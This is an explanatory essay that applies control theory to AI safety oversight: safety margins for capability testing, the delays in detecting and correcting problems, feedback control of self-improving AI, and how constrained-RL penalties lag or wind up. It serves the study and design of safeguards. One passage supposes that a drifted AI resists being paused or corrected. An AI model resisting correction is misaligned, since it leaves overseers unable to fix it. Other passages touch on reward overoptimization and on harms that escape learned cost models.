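Suppose a company tests its models at regular intervals and strengthens its safeguards when a score passes a trigger level. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger and nothing happens until the next test. Capability keeps growing during that interval and during the response delay that follows, and a jump may come on top. The safety margin above the trigger must therefore be at least

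M = r(τ + D) + J

where r is the growth rate, τ the test interval, D the response delay counted from the test, and J the largest jump, measured in points above the trend.

If capability grows 14 points a year, tests run every six months and a response takes three months, ordinary growth can add 10.5 points before the response is complete. A jump worth seven months of trend, which is how far ahead Claude Mythos Preview was in exploiting software flaws, adds another 8.2, so the margin has to be about 18.7 points.

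These numbers are only illustrative. The growth rate comes from a general index and the seven months from a separate index of hacking ability. Nobody knows how many points on either scale separate a safe model from a dangerous one.

| Test interval | Response delay | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 18.7 points |
| 6 months | 1.5 months | 16.9 points |
| 1 month | 3 months | 12.8 points |
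| 1 month | 1.5 months | 11.1 points |
| None (constant testing) | None | 8.2 points |

Monthly tests reduce the margin to about 12.8 points, but they don't shrink the jump, which now makes up almost two thirds of the margin. To shrink the jump, a company has to take smaller steps, for example by testing several intermediate versions of a model during training and stopping to strengthen its safeguards between them.

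Frequent testing does make it less likely that two jumps will occur before the company can respond to the first. If jumps came at random about once a year, the chance of two or more would be 17% in a nine-month window and 4% in a four-month window. A second jump of the same size would add 8.2 points.

The formula also treats the test score as exact. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 extended eight points above its score, so a model that appears just below the trigger might really be eight points above it. A company relying on a single such score would have to add those eight points to its margin, bringing it to nearly 27.

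### Problems that grow by themselves

A bigger margin is enough when capability grows steadily and the correction, once in place, is strong enough to work. But some problems grow faster the larger they get. A computer worm, for example, spreads from every machine it has already infected.

Let x be the size of such a problem. It grows at a rate a, and the correction u can remove at most U per month:

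dx/dt = ax − u, with u no larger than U

At size x, the problem adds ax every month. Even at full strength, the correction can shrink it only if ax is less than U, which means that x must be below U/a when the correction starts. A problem that begins with a jump and then grows unchecked for a time t will have multiplied by exp(at). The largest jump from which the scheme can recover is therefore

x_max = (U/a) exp(−at)

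If the problem doubles every six months, a is about 0.116 per month. With U = 1 per month, the scheme can recover from a jump of up to 8.7 units if it responds at once, 6.1 units if it responds after three months, and 2.2 units after twelve. Each further six months of delay halves the limit, and the company would have to double the strength of its correction to compensate. Faster growth lowers the limit even when there is no delay, and it makes each month of delay reduce the limit by a larger fraction. If the problem doubles every three months, the limit is 4.3 units with no delay and less than 0.3 after twelve months.

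Close to the limit, it can be hard to tell whether a correction is working. Suppose the problem has reached 9 units when the correction starts at full strength. After a year it will have grown to only about 10, which might look like success, but it will reach 14 after two years and 31 after three. Below the limit, recovery can be just as slow at first. A problem of 8 units takes about 22 months to disappear, while one of 4 units takes about five months.

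### Experience with unstable systems

Control engineers call a system unstable if small deviations grow when nothing corrects them. A controller of limited strength can hold such a system only near its target, as Gunter Stein argued in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. Far enough from the target, even the maximum correction can't reverse the growth. A strong enough correction also fails if it can't change quickly enough. In *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants*, Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002) add that this can happen without a large jump, since ordinary disturbances or measurement noise may require more correction than is available.

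Stein used broomsticks to show why speed matters. Most people can balance a long stick on one hand, but a short stick falls too quickly for human reactions. The printed lecture, Stein (2003), applies the same reasoning to the X-29, a research airplane with forward-swept wings. A deviation in the X-29's pitch could grow at a rate of up to 6 per second, which made flying it by hand like balancing a one-foot stick. The airplane's sensors, computers and structure could reliably follow changes only up to about 40 per second.

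Stein could show from these two numbers, without designing a controller, that no design would meet the usual military safety margins. Several teams had used advanced design software that hid the limit, and they discovered it only late in the process. The X-29 flew because it got an exemption.

Stein's rule of thumb is that a control loop should be able to follow changes at least ten times faster than the system diverges. For a problem that doubles every six months, this would mean reacting within about 26 days. The rule is for aircraft and applies only roughly here, but it suggests that a three-month response leaves little room for error. The recovery limit of 6.1 units is less strict because it assumes that the correction, once started, is always applied at full strength and without mistakes.

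The Saab Gripen, a fighter jet, was also unstable without its computers. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, although the control hardware seems to have worked. The cause was a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. The surfaces keep up with commands for small movements but lag behind commands for large ones, and the correction then arrives so late that it can make the next deviation worse. In simulations of the X-29 with limits of this kind, the airplane diverged after a command only slightly larger than one it had handled. Tests with small disturbances can therefore make a control scheme look much safer than it is.

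After a Gripen crashed, Saab redesigned the software, but another Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons, and only the next redesign succeeded. A delay budget should allow for failed corrections. If each attempt takes three months and has a two-in-three chance of working, the average delay is four and a half months.

Chernobyl is Stein's most serious example. At low power the reactor was unstable, because extra steam in its tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident in April 1986, the power fell to 30 megawatts after an operator forgot to engage an automatic control. The operators raised it to 200 by pulling out some of the control rods that slow the reaction, and later pulled out more. Only six to eight rods remained in the core, although the rules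 required at least 30. The operators also disabled two sets of automatic shutdown circuits.

When the operators started a planned test, the steam increased and the control system inserted all its available rods at full speed. Stein describes this as "too little control authority, applied too slowly." He estimates that the power doubled in less than half a second near the end and reached about 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

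His account simplifies the physics. Later investigations found that the graphite ends of the rods had at first strengthened the reaction as they entered the core. But he makes a good case that by the time the problem appeared, the operators had already used up their ability to correct it. He thinks there would still have been time to save the plant if the shutdown circuits had remained on. He also blames the designers for relying on written rules when they could have installed hardware to enforce them.

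### Steering an AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, would give small errors many chances to grow. Much of the classic writing on alignment assumed that developers would have to give such a system exactly the right values at the start.

One objection to this comes from control theory. A rocket aimed perfectly at Mars would still miss by a huge distance after a little turbulence on the way up, so spacecraft measure their deviations and correct them along the way. Developers might likewise start with a model with decent values, test it after each round of improvement and retrain it if its values drift. They wouldn't need a complete theory of how self-improvement affects values.

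For a correction to arrive in time, developers need to define the target and measure how far the model is from it. Their tests have to cover the important ways values can go wrong and give results faster than the model changes. Their corrections, such as further training or direct edits to the model's internal activity, have to reach all of those failures and push in the right direction, which the control rods at Chernobyl did not do at first. The model also has to start close enough to the target, which is equivalent to keeping x below U/a.

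Developers can pause an AI system between rounds for as long as their tests take, an advantage over aircraft engineers, who can't stop an airplane in midair. If each round involves weeks or months of training, people can also take part in every check.

Pausing between rounds doesn't help with an error that the tests miss, because the delay that matters is the number of rounds before the error is detected. Suppose each round multiplies an error by 1.5, and developers can remove one unit of error between rounds. They can then control any error smaller than 2 units. If the tests miss an error for two rounds, the developers can recover only if it started below about 0.9 units.

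The argument also assumes that a mostly aligned AI would accept being paused, or at least wouldn't resist. This seems reasonable while the errors are small. But if the system had drifted far enough to resist, developers would be less able to correct it when correction was most needed. Feedback therefore looks promising against slow drift from a good starting point, but much less so against a large change in values within a single round.

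### Acting on stale data

Delay can also destabilize a system that would be stable if corrections were prompt. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each step, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behavior. Radical behavior brought the highest reward unless an institution punished it, and the chance of punishment depended on how radical the population had been a certain number of steps earlier.

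Itkin ran each setup 50 times for 500 steps. A run counted as a runaway if the radical share of the population went above 40% at any point in the second half.

| Delay in steps | Agents that ignore the alarm | Agents that follow the current alarm | Agents that learn from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

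Agents that followed the current alarm had no memory of past punishment and became radical whenever the alarm was low. With a delay of two steps, 90% of their runs were still stable, but with three steps 62% ran away. The learning agents did better because earlier punishments made them more hesitant to exploit a quiet period. "Runaway" is a rather strong word for these results, since the radical share rose and fell in large waves but averaged no more than 30% over the second half of any run.

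The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Near the balance point, a deviation y follows

dy/dt = −b·y(t − Δ)

where b is the strength of the correction and Δ is the age of the data. The system is stable only if bΔ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. If b is 0.5 per month, the data can be up to about 3.1 months old. With older data, the correction is still pushing after the problem has gone, and the system swings too far the other way. Halving the strength doubles the delay that the scheme can tolerate. The simulation showed the same tendency. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaways rose from 16% with the most gradual response to 64% with the sharpest.

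But a weak correction can't keep up with a problem that grows by itself. If the problem grows at rate a, and the correction is proportional to the problem's last known size, then b has to be larger than a, and Δ has to be less than 1/a. For a problem that doubles every six months, Δ has to be less than about 8.7 months. If the data are older than that, no choice of b will make this simple kind of scheme stable.

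Itkin also tried a regulator that learned how hard to punish but had to use the same stale data. Against learning agents, with a delay of six steps, it reduced runaways from 32% to 20%, while smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. The confidence interval for the reduction in runaways includes zero, so the result is only suggestive. But a regulator could plausibly learn not to overreact even when its data on the agents is out of date.

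Real users and attackers have far more than three options, so the percentages don't carry over to AI companies. The ranking of the three kinds of agents is more reliable, since it stayed the same on a denser network and with different definitions of a runaway. For a company, the nearest equivalent of the agents that follow the alarm is probably attackers who watch for monitoring to loosen.

### Whether AI progress feeds on itself

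The right calculation for AI depends partly on whether progress is self-reinforcing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely extreme scenarios were, but considered automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes two opposing forces. Better AI systems do more and better research, which leads to better systems, but new improvements also become harder to find. Progress keeps speeding up, even without more computers, if each doubling of total research effort makes AI software more than twice as good, and gradually slows if the software becomes less than twice as good.

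The most direct evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

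The size of the effect is less certain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimates a 1.9-fold increase on Anthropic's index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The finding surprised many people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A safety scheme based on that forecast would have assumed a growth rate much lower than METR's estimate.

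Cotra argues that if AI progress doubles in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If both had contributed equally to earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Algorithmic research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labor, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises the labor estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

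If Cotra is right, researchers who work ten times as fast are producing only twice the progress, which suggests strongly diminishing returns. But AI labor could keep growing much faster than a human workforce ever did, and Cotra calculates that naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

OpenAI measures how well its agents handle research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

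These figures don't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. If agents did half the work on every project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, projects would still take half as long as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also says that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress below the growth in its metrics. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

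Google DeepMind has described AI's role in its research in two quite different ways. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

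Both statements could be true, since AI might do a large share of the work while the overall pace stays the same if other sources of progress have weakened. DeepMind may also have seen new evidence after October. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the company's internal data. It released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but frequent releases don't prove that capability is growing faster.

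There is fairly strong evidence that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, but it's much less clear whether the speed-up will keep compounding. The next table shows how the required margin changes with what we assume about compounding, again with a three-month response and a jump of 8.2 points. The nine-month doubling in the last row is arbitrary.

| Growth in capability | Margin with tests every six months | Margin with monthly tests |
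|---|---|---|
| Steady, 14 points a year | 18.7 | 12.8 |
| Steady, 28 points a year | 29.2 | 17.5 |
| Starts at 28 points a year, and the pace doubles every nine months | 38.5 | 19.1 |

Monthly tests save about 6 points in the first row and about 19 in the last. So a company that suspects progress is compounding, but can't prove it, has a good reason to test more often and respond faster.

AI could also shorten the delays. OpenAI expects an automated researcher to be able to work on safety and alignment too. If growth doubled to 28 points a year but AI also halved the test interval and the response delay, the margin would be 18.7 points again. Detection and building seem the most likely stages to speed up this much. A decision by a company's management probably won't, and a new law is even less likely to.

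## Adjusting safety penalties during training

Even when a training program adjusts a safety penalty after every update, it responds to violations only after they happen. The usual method tends to react late and then overcorrect. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, because researchers can let them crash thousands of times while comparing methods.

### The usual update

Reinforcement learning changes a system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, so that it earns more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, such as the number of collisions, and a limit d on the average cost:

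maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) its expected total reward and C(π) its expected total cost. Ordinary training methods can't handle a limit directly, so developers turn it into a penalty:

maximize R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If it is too small, breaking the limit pays. If it is too large, the policy gives up most of its reward to avoid small costs. The right value differs between tasks and changes as the policy learns, so the program adjusts it as training proceeds:

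λ_new = max(0, λ_old + K(C − d))

K sets the speed of adjustment. The "max" stops λ from becoming negative, which would reward violations.

Suppose the limit is 25, K is 0.01, and the cost in three successive updates is 35, 40 and 30. The weight λ rises by 0.10, then 0.15, then 0.05. The total rise of 0.30 is K times 30, the sum of the errors (cost minus limit). As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus K times the sum of all past errors, which makes the update a form of integral action. If the cost then drops to 20, λ falls by only 0.05 and stays 0.25 above its starting value, because the earlier errors are still in the sum.

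The penalty lags behind the cost because it follows the running sum of the excess over the limit. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, so it peaks when the cost gets back to the limit. By then the penalty is too strong, and the cost keeps falling. The penalty weakens while the cost is below the limit and is weakest when the cost rises back through it. If the excess follows sin(ωt), its running sum follows −cos(ωt), so the penalty runs a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. When a full cycle takes 200 updates, the penalty peaks 50 updates after the cost.

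Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, noticed this quarter-cycle lag in the training curves of simulated robots and recognized it as a typical sign of a badly tuned integral controller. Mathematicians had proved that the usual update eventually finds a good policy that respects the limit, but their proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy. As Stooke and colleagues point out, training may then produce many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. These violations are a serious problem if the system has access to real computers while it trains, though they hardly matter if people will only use the final policy.

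### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues added the two other parts of a PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·S + K_D·(rise in C since the last update))

S is the running sum of past errors. The proportional term depends only on the current excess, so it acts at once and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term acts when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. It ignores falling costs, so an improvement doesn't weaken the penalty. The sum is still necessary because a proportional term alone would fade as the cost approached the limit and couldn't counter steady pressure to exceed it.

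A simple model shows how much these terms might help after a capability jump. Suppose a robot is exactly at its cost limit when it learns a new skill, and the skill pushes its cost up by 0.5 with every update. Let y be the excess over the limit, r the push from the skill, u the extra penalty since the jump, and p the strength of the penalty's effect:

dy/dt = r − p·u

With integral action alone, u is K times the running sum of y, and the excess swings up and down with a height of r/√(pK). The table uses pK = 0.0025. The proportional term is just strong enough to prevent these swings, and the derivative term halves the speed at which the cost first rises.

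| Rule | Highest excess | Reached after | What the cost does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral only | 10.0 | 31 updates | Falls to 10 below the limit and keeps swinging |
| Integral only, K four times as large | 5.0 | 16 updates | Falls to 5 below the limit and keeps swinging |
| Integral and proportional | 3.7 | 20 updates | Returns to the limit and stays there |
| Integral, proportional and derivative | 3.2 | 31 updates | Returns to the limit and stays there |

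In the first row, the penalty reaches the right strength after 31 updates, when the excess is at its highest, and then climbs to twice that strength before falling. The derivative term adds little here because the cost starts at the limit. If the cost started well below the limit, the derivative term could raise the penalty before any violation. In every row, doubling the strength of the jump would double the excess.

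The model omits the damping that usually makes swings die away in real training, and the noise in measured costs that makes strong reactions risky. Both appeared in the experiments, which used Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks. In these tasks, a robot earns rewards for reaching goals in an arena and incurs costs for touching hazards, which often lie in its way. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints.

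With the usual update, the cost overshot the limit or oscillated in most of these tasks. In one difficult Doggo task, it kept swinging throughout training. Adding a proportional term damped the swings while keeping rewards high. Stooke and colleagues also found that the proportional term reduced total violations during training in four tasks, over a wide range of integral gains. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and could slow the cost's approach to the limit.

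Raising the integral gain alone also suppressed the swings, but the robot then earned less reward. At a gain of 0.1, a hundred times the moderate setting, noisy measurements made the penalty jump between its extremes. With the moderate gain and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady, so the robot could keep learning its task at every update.

### Later comparisons

It isn't clear that the PID rule leads to safer final policies. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. In 2,000 runs, they held λ at various fixed values to find how much reward was possible at each level of cost. The other 480 used two cost limits per task to compare three methods: a fixed λ chosen from the first set of runs, the usual integral update, and an update with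 proportional and integral terms. No method was best throughout, and changing only the cost limit often changed the ranking.

The usual update kept its average final cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and the proportional-integral update did so in 9. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the proportional-integral update ended with a cost of about 27.

Spoor and colleagues' results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. They measured the last 5% of training, but the proportional term is mainly meant to prevent violations earlier. They also tried only one setting of it, with no derivative term and an integral gain of 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the usual update. Their results are better evidence that the settings need care than that the proportional term is useless.

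Spoor and colleagues also found that the same limit can be easy or hard to respect, depending on the task. Lowering the limit slightly reduces reward a lot at some levels and hardly at all at others, so a method tested at one convenient limit may do badly at another. Individual runs often broke the limit even when the average didn't. The researchers therefore ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need, as a safety margin.

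### Separate penalties for separate situations

A limit on average cost allows a policy to be very safe in most situations and dangerous in a few. One answer is to give each situation its own λ, with a neural network producing these weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this makes the lag worse. λ already lags behind changes in the policy, and the network spreads each error to similar situations. It may penalize harmless behavior that resembles something dangerous. It may also lose the penalty for a dangerous situation as the policy changes, although the danger remains. A new skill could later bring the policy back to that situation without the penalty.

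Their remedy is to add a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. If F is the size of the violation and ρ the strength of the new penalty, the total is

λF + (ρ/2)F²

and each further unit of violation costs λ + ρF. The pressure therefore rises as soon as the violation does, before λ has moved at all. This is the proportional term in another form, and mathematicians have known the technique since 1969. The program raises ρ, up to a ceiling, whenever violations remain too large, and never lowers it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights settle at the right values, but only if reward is a concave and cost a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true of neural networks.

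### Estimating the pressure behind violations

Another way to speed up the response is to estimate how hard the rest of training is pushing the cost upward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from engineering. ADRC treats everything that moves the cost, apart from the penalty, as a single disturbance. The program compares the actual change in cost with the change expected from the penalty alone, attributes the difference to the disturbance, and adds enough penalty to cancel it. In the simple model above, the program would estimate r directly, without waiting for the sum of past errors to grow large enough.

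The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the untrained policy's cost and gradually falls to the real limit. This prevents an abrupt reaction at the start but deliberately permits some early violations.

ADRC reduced the share of training spent in violation by up to 74% relative to PID. That figure matches the best result in a test of different settings, where a simulated racing car's violation rate fell from 79% to 20%. In the main comparison, across four learning algorithms and two tasks, the reductions ranged from 3% to 42%. Much of the gain apparently came from the moving target. In one test, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%.

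The program estimates the "disturbance" from costs it has already measured, so it cannot anticipate a jump. The resulting formula is a PID rule applied to the distance between the cost and the moving target. It can shorten the response to a jump, but only after the cost has started to change. Once the target has come down to the limit, it also gives no special help with a jump late in training.

### Penalties based on predictions

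*Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets penalty weights by looking ahead. It uses model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps, carries out the first one and then plans again. Before each policy update, the program simulates the next 20 updates and finds the series of penalty weights that minimizes the predicted violations. It applies the first weight, updates the policy and repeats the calculation.

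They tested it on two textbook problems, keeping a moving point within a range of positions and balancing a pole on a cart that must not roll too far. They measured safety by the size of the safe region, which is the share of starting positions from which the policy stays within its limits. For the moving point, the safe region was up to 7.2% larger than with PID, at a similar reward.

Both problems have known equations, so the simulation is accurate and takes little compute. For a large AI model, simulating 20 updates before every real one would multiply the compute needed for training, and the simulation would have to predict how the model's behavior changes, including any sudden jump in capability. A simulation based only on what the current policy can do won't predict which penalties will become necessary after the policy discovers something new.

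### Do warning signals give any warning?

A less demanding way to anticipate violations would be to use a signal that appears before them. In many driving simulators, the cost stays at zero until the car hits something, even when a crash is visibly imminent. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to get an earlier signal from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. They used it to compare simulator images with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Scores for descriptions of good situations increased the reward, and scores for descriptions of bad ones entered the update of λ.

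The results were mixed. With CLIP, the share of episodes with very high costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest driving level but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest. There was no detectable change in two other settings. The improvement on the hardest level may have come partly from less driving, since 28.6% of episodes there combined zero cost with a very low return, compared with 5.2% without CLIP.

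Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the scores gave any warning of collisions on a simulated Formula One track. For moments when the car wasn't touching anything, they checked whether the scores were higher if a collision would follow within 1 to 40 steps. On their measure, 0.5 is chance level and higher values mean that the signal rises before contact. All 96 results were between 0.15 and 0.50. Simply counting the steps since the start of the episode gave 0.51 to 0.61.

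A score that reliably fell before a crash could also serve as a warning if reversed. But the pattern weakened when the researchers adjusted for differences between episodes, with results between 0.32 and 0.50. They didn't run this test in the simulator where high-cost episodes had become rarer, so the score might still work as a warning there.

The bad-description scores hardly affected λ either. Training ended with an average cost of 40.2 when the update included them and 40.7 when it didn't, against a limit of 25. With only three runs of each kind, that difference is meaningless. In the training records, the scores never contributed more than 0.005 to the update, while the typical gap between cost and limit was about 15, which explains why the difference was so small.

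Giving the scores more weight wouldn't have solved the main problem. The update used the average score over completed episodes in each block of 20,000 steps, which discards all information about when a score was high. Tetteh and Fleming point out that even a perfect crash detector would have this problem. If its average rises and falls with the cost, adding it to the update has the same effect as choosing a slightly different cost limit. A warning is useful only if the system acts on it before the crash, which it can't do by recalculating a penalty after thousands of steps.

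### Soft penalties and hard overrides

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to keep unstable machines balanced and decide how long to wait before each new command, since frequent commands use up communication capacity. At every decision, a simple calculation predicted whether the machine would tilt too far before the next decision. The study compared two uses of this prediction.

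In the soft version, a positive prediction reduced the agent's reward, and the usual update adjusted the size of the reduction. In the hard version, the program replaced the agent's command with one from a simple backup controller and made the next decision as soon as possible. The table shows the share of time steps when the machine was actually past its tilt limit, averaged over three training runs.

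| Machine | Soft penalty, best saved version | Soft penalty, final version | Hard override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0% |
| Pole on a cart | 0% | 0.26% | 0% |
| Drone moving in two dimensions | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0% |

The soft penalty did worse than these figures show. For the pole on a cart, the simulation ended as soon as the pole passed the tilt limit, so a violation couldn't last, and many episodes with the final version ended early. The results for the pendulum's final version also varied enormously between the three runs.

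The agents with the override performed better as well. Those with a soft penalty waited 21% to 52% less time between commands, apparently because they had to stay further from the limit. The override also helped when conditions changed without warning. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart-pole system 30% lighter than in training, the backup took over on about 14% of steps, up from almost none, and the pole stayed up.

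However, a soft penalty also produced no violations when used with a different learning algorithm on a drone moving in three dimensions. And the override's guarantee is narrower than the zeros in the table suggest. For the three machines in the table, the guarantee is that the backup never moves a simplified version of the machine further from balance, by one overall measure. It doesn't prove that the tilt stays within its limit at every moment.

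An override needs a prediction that is right most of the time and a fallback known to be safe. Engineers have both for a pendulum near its balance point. For an AI agent, refusing to run a command is often a reasonable fallback, but no equation predicts whether the command will do harm. An override also doesn't change the agent's own tendencies unless training penalizes the blocked actions too, as it did in these experiments.

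### Penalties in language-model training

Developers of language models have used similar loops for years. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write text that people preferred. To stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward, they penalized its KL divergence, a measure of how far its output had drifted from that of the original model. They set a target for the drift and adjusted the weight β of the penalty automatically:

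β_new = β_old × (1 + 0.1·e)

Here e is the excess over the target as a fraction of the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. Ziegler and colleagues called this a proportional controller, but each update multiplies the previous weight, so the logarithm of β adds up past errors. This makes it integral action again, with the same tendency to lag.

The limits on e prevent wild swings in β, but they also keep it from changing by more than 2% per update. Doubling β takes about 35 updates, and a tenfold increase takes about 116, however far the model has drifted. The Gripen's control surfaces had a similar limit on how fast they could move. KL divergence is also only an indirect measure of safety, because a model can change a great deal without becoming dangerous, or become harmful after only a small change in its output.

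*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, applied the full constrained method to a language model, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rated answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained one model to predict each kind of rating. The helpfulness model supplied the reward, the harmlessness model supplied the penalty, and a Lagrange multiplier balanced the two. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to a set of test prompts had fallen from about 53% to 2.5%. Each round also used new ratings, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the drop.

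Ted Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers for a different purpose in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). Past a certain point, a higher score from a reward model often goes with worse text, because the language model has learned to raise the score without improving the text. Moskovitz's team estimated that point for each of several scores and used multipliers to keep training from pushing the scores past it.

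The robot experiments are a weak guide to how such loops would handle a large model that suddenly becomes more capable, partly because the cost is measured differently. A simulator counts every collision correctly, whereas the cost in *Safe RLHF* is another model's estimate of what human raters would think. If a language model learns to do harm in a way that the raters never saw, the estimated cost may not rise. In that case, the loop can't correct for the harm, however its proportional, integral and derivative terms are set.

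Scale is another difference. Tetteh and Fleming trained driving policies with two layers of 64 units and could repeat each experiment with several random starts. A company usually can't repeat a large training run ten times to find good settings for its penalty. It has to take those settings from smaller models, but Spoor and colleagues found that even changing the cost limit on the same task could change which method worked best.

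The robots also improved gradually at tasks that stayed the same, so none of these comparisons shows what a penalty does when ability jumps partway through training. The closest evidence is a side experiment in which Stooke and colleagues multiplied all the rewards by ten. The controller then behaved as if its gains were ten times smaller, because the penalty had to become ten times larger to have the same influence. A skill that suddenly made violations earn much more reward would probably have a similar effect, making the correction too slow just when it needed to be fast.

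The safety penalty can be made less sensitive to the scale of the rewards by rescaling the effect of the cost at each update to match the current effect of the reward. In experiments with this method, learning was almost the same whether the rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. But the scale stayed fixed throughout each run, so the experiments didn't test a sudden change during training. A more direct test would be to disable one of a robot's abilities, restore it halfway through training, and measure how far the cost rises above the limit and how long it stays there.

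## Windup: how stored-up error delays the next response

A penalty can also respond late because of errors stored long before the jump. In windup, the running sum of errors keeps changing while the penalty is stuck at its lowest or highest setting, so new errors have to cancel the stored ones before the penalty can move again. Unlike most causes of delay, windup is a bookkeeping fault that a line or two of code can usually fix.

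### Credit from a quiet period

Suppose a training program keeps a stored value v and adds K times the latest error to it at every update. It uses v as the penalty weight λ, unless v is negative, in which case the weight is zero:

v_new = v + K(C − d)

λ = max(0, v)

Suppose the speed of adjustment, K, is 0.1 and v starts at zero. For 50 updates the measured cost, C, is 10 below the limit, d, so v falls by 1 each time and ends at −50. The weight stays at zero throughout, so nobody watching it would notice anything wrong. Then the system learns a skill that pushes the cost to 20 above the limit, and only a weight of 10 will bring it back.

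The stored value v now rises by 2 per update. It takes 25 updates to get back to zero, during which there is no penalty, and another 5 to reach 10. If the program had stopped v from falling below zero during the quiet period, the penalty would have reached 10 after 5 updates. If the violation stays constant until the penalty reaches 10, the total excess over the limit is 600 without the stop and 100 with it.

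These totals don't depend on the violation staying constant. With K at 0.1, v rises by 60, from −50 to 10, once the excesses add up to 600, whether they come as thirty violations of 20 or as hundreds of smaller ones. During the quiet period, the system ran 10 below the limit for 50 updates, a total of 500, so its later violations can also total 500 before it faces any penalty. A quiet period twice as long would double that amount.

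The usual update in constrained reinforcement learning avoids this because it cuts off the weight at zero and calculates the next weight from the result. The fault appears when a programmer stores the sum separately and cuts off only the output, an easy mistake when adding proportional and derivative terms. The PID rule in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) cuts off the sum at zero as well. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, consider a plain running sum unsuitable for limits of this kind because it falls without bound while the system stays within the limit.

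Some penalties are almost always zero. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained simulated robots under a cost limit, and for one four-legged robot the penalty weight was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates. During almost all the other updates, a running sum of error without windup protection could have built up credit for staying under the limit.

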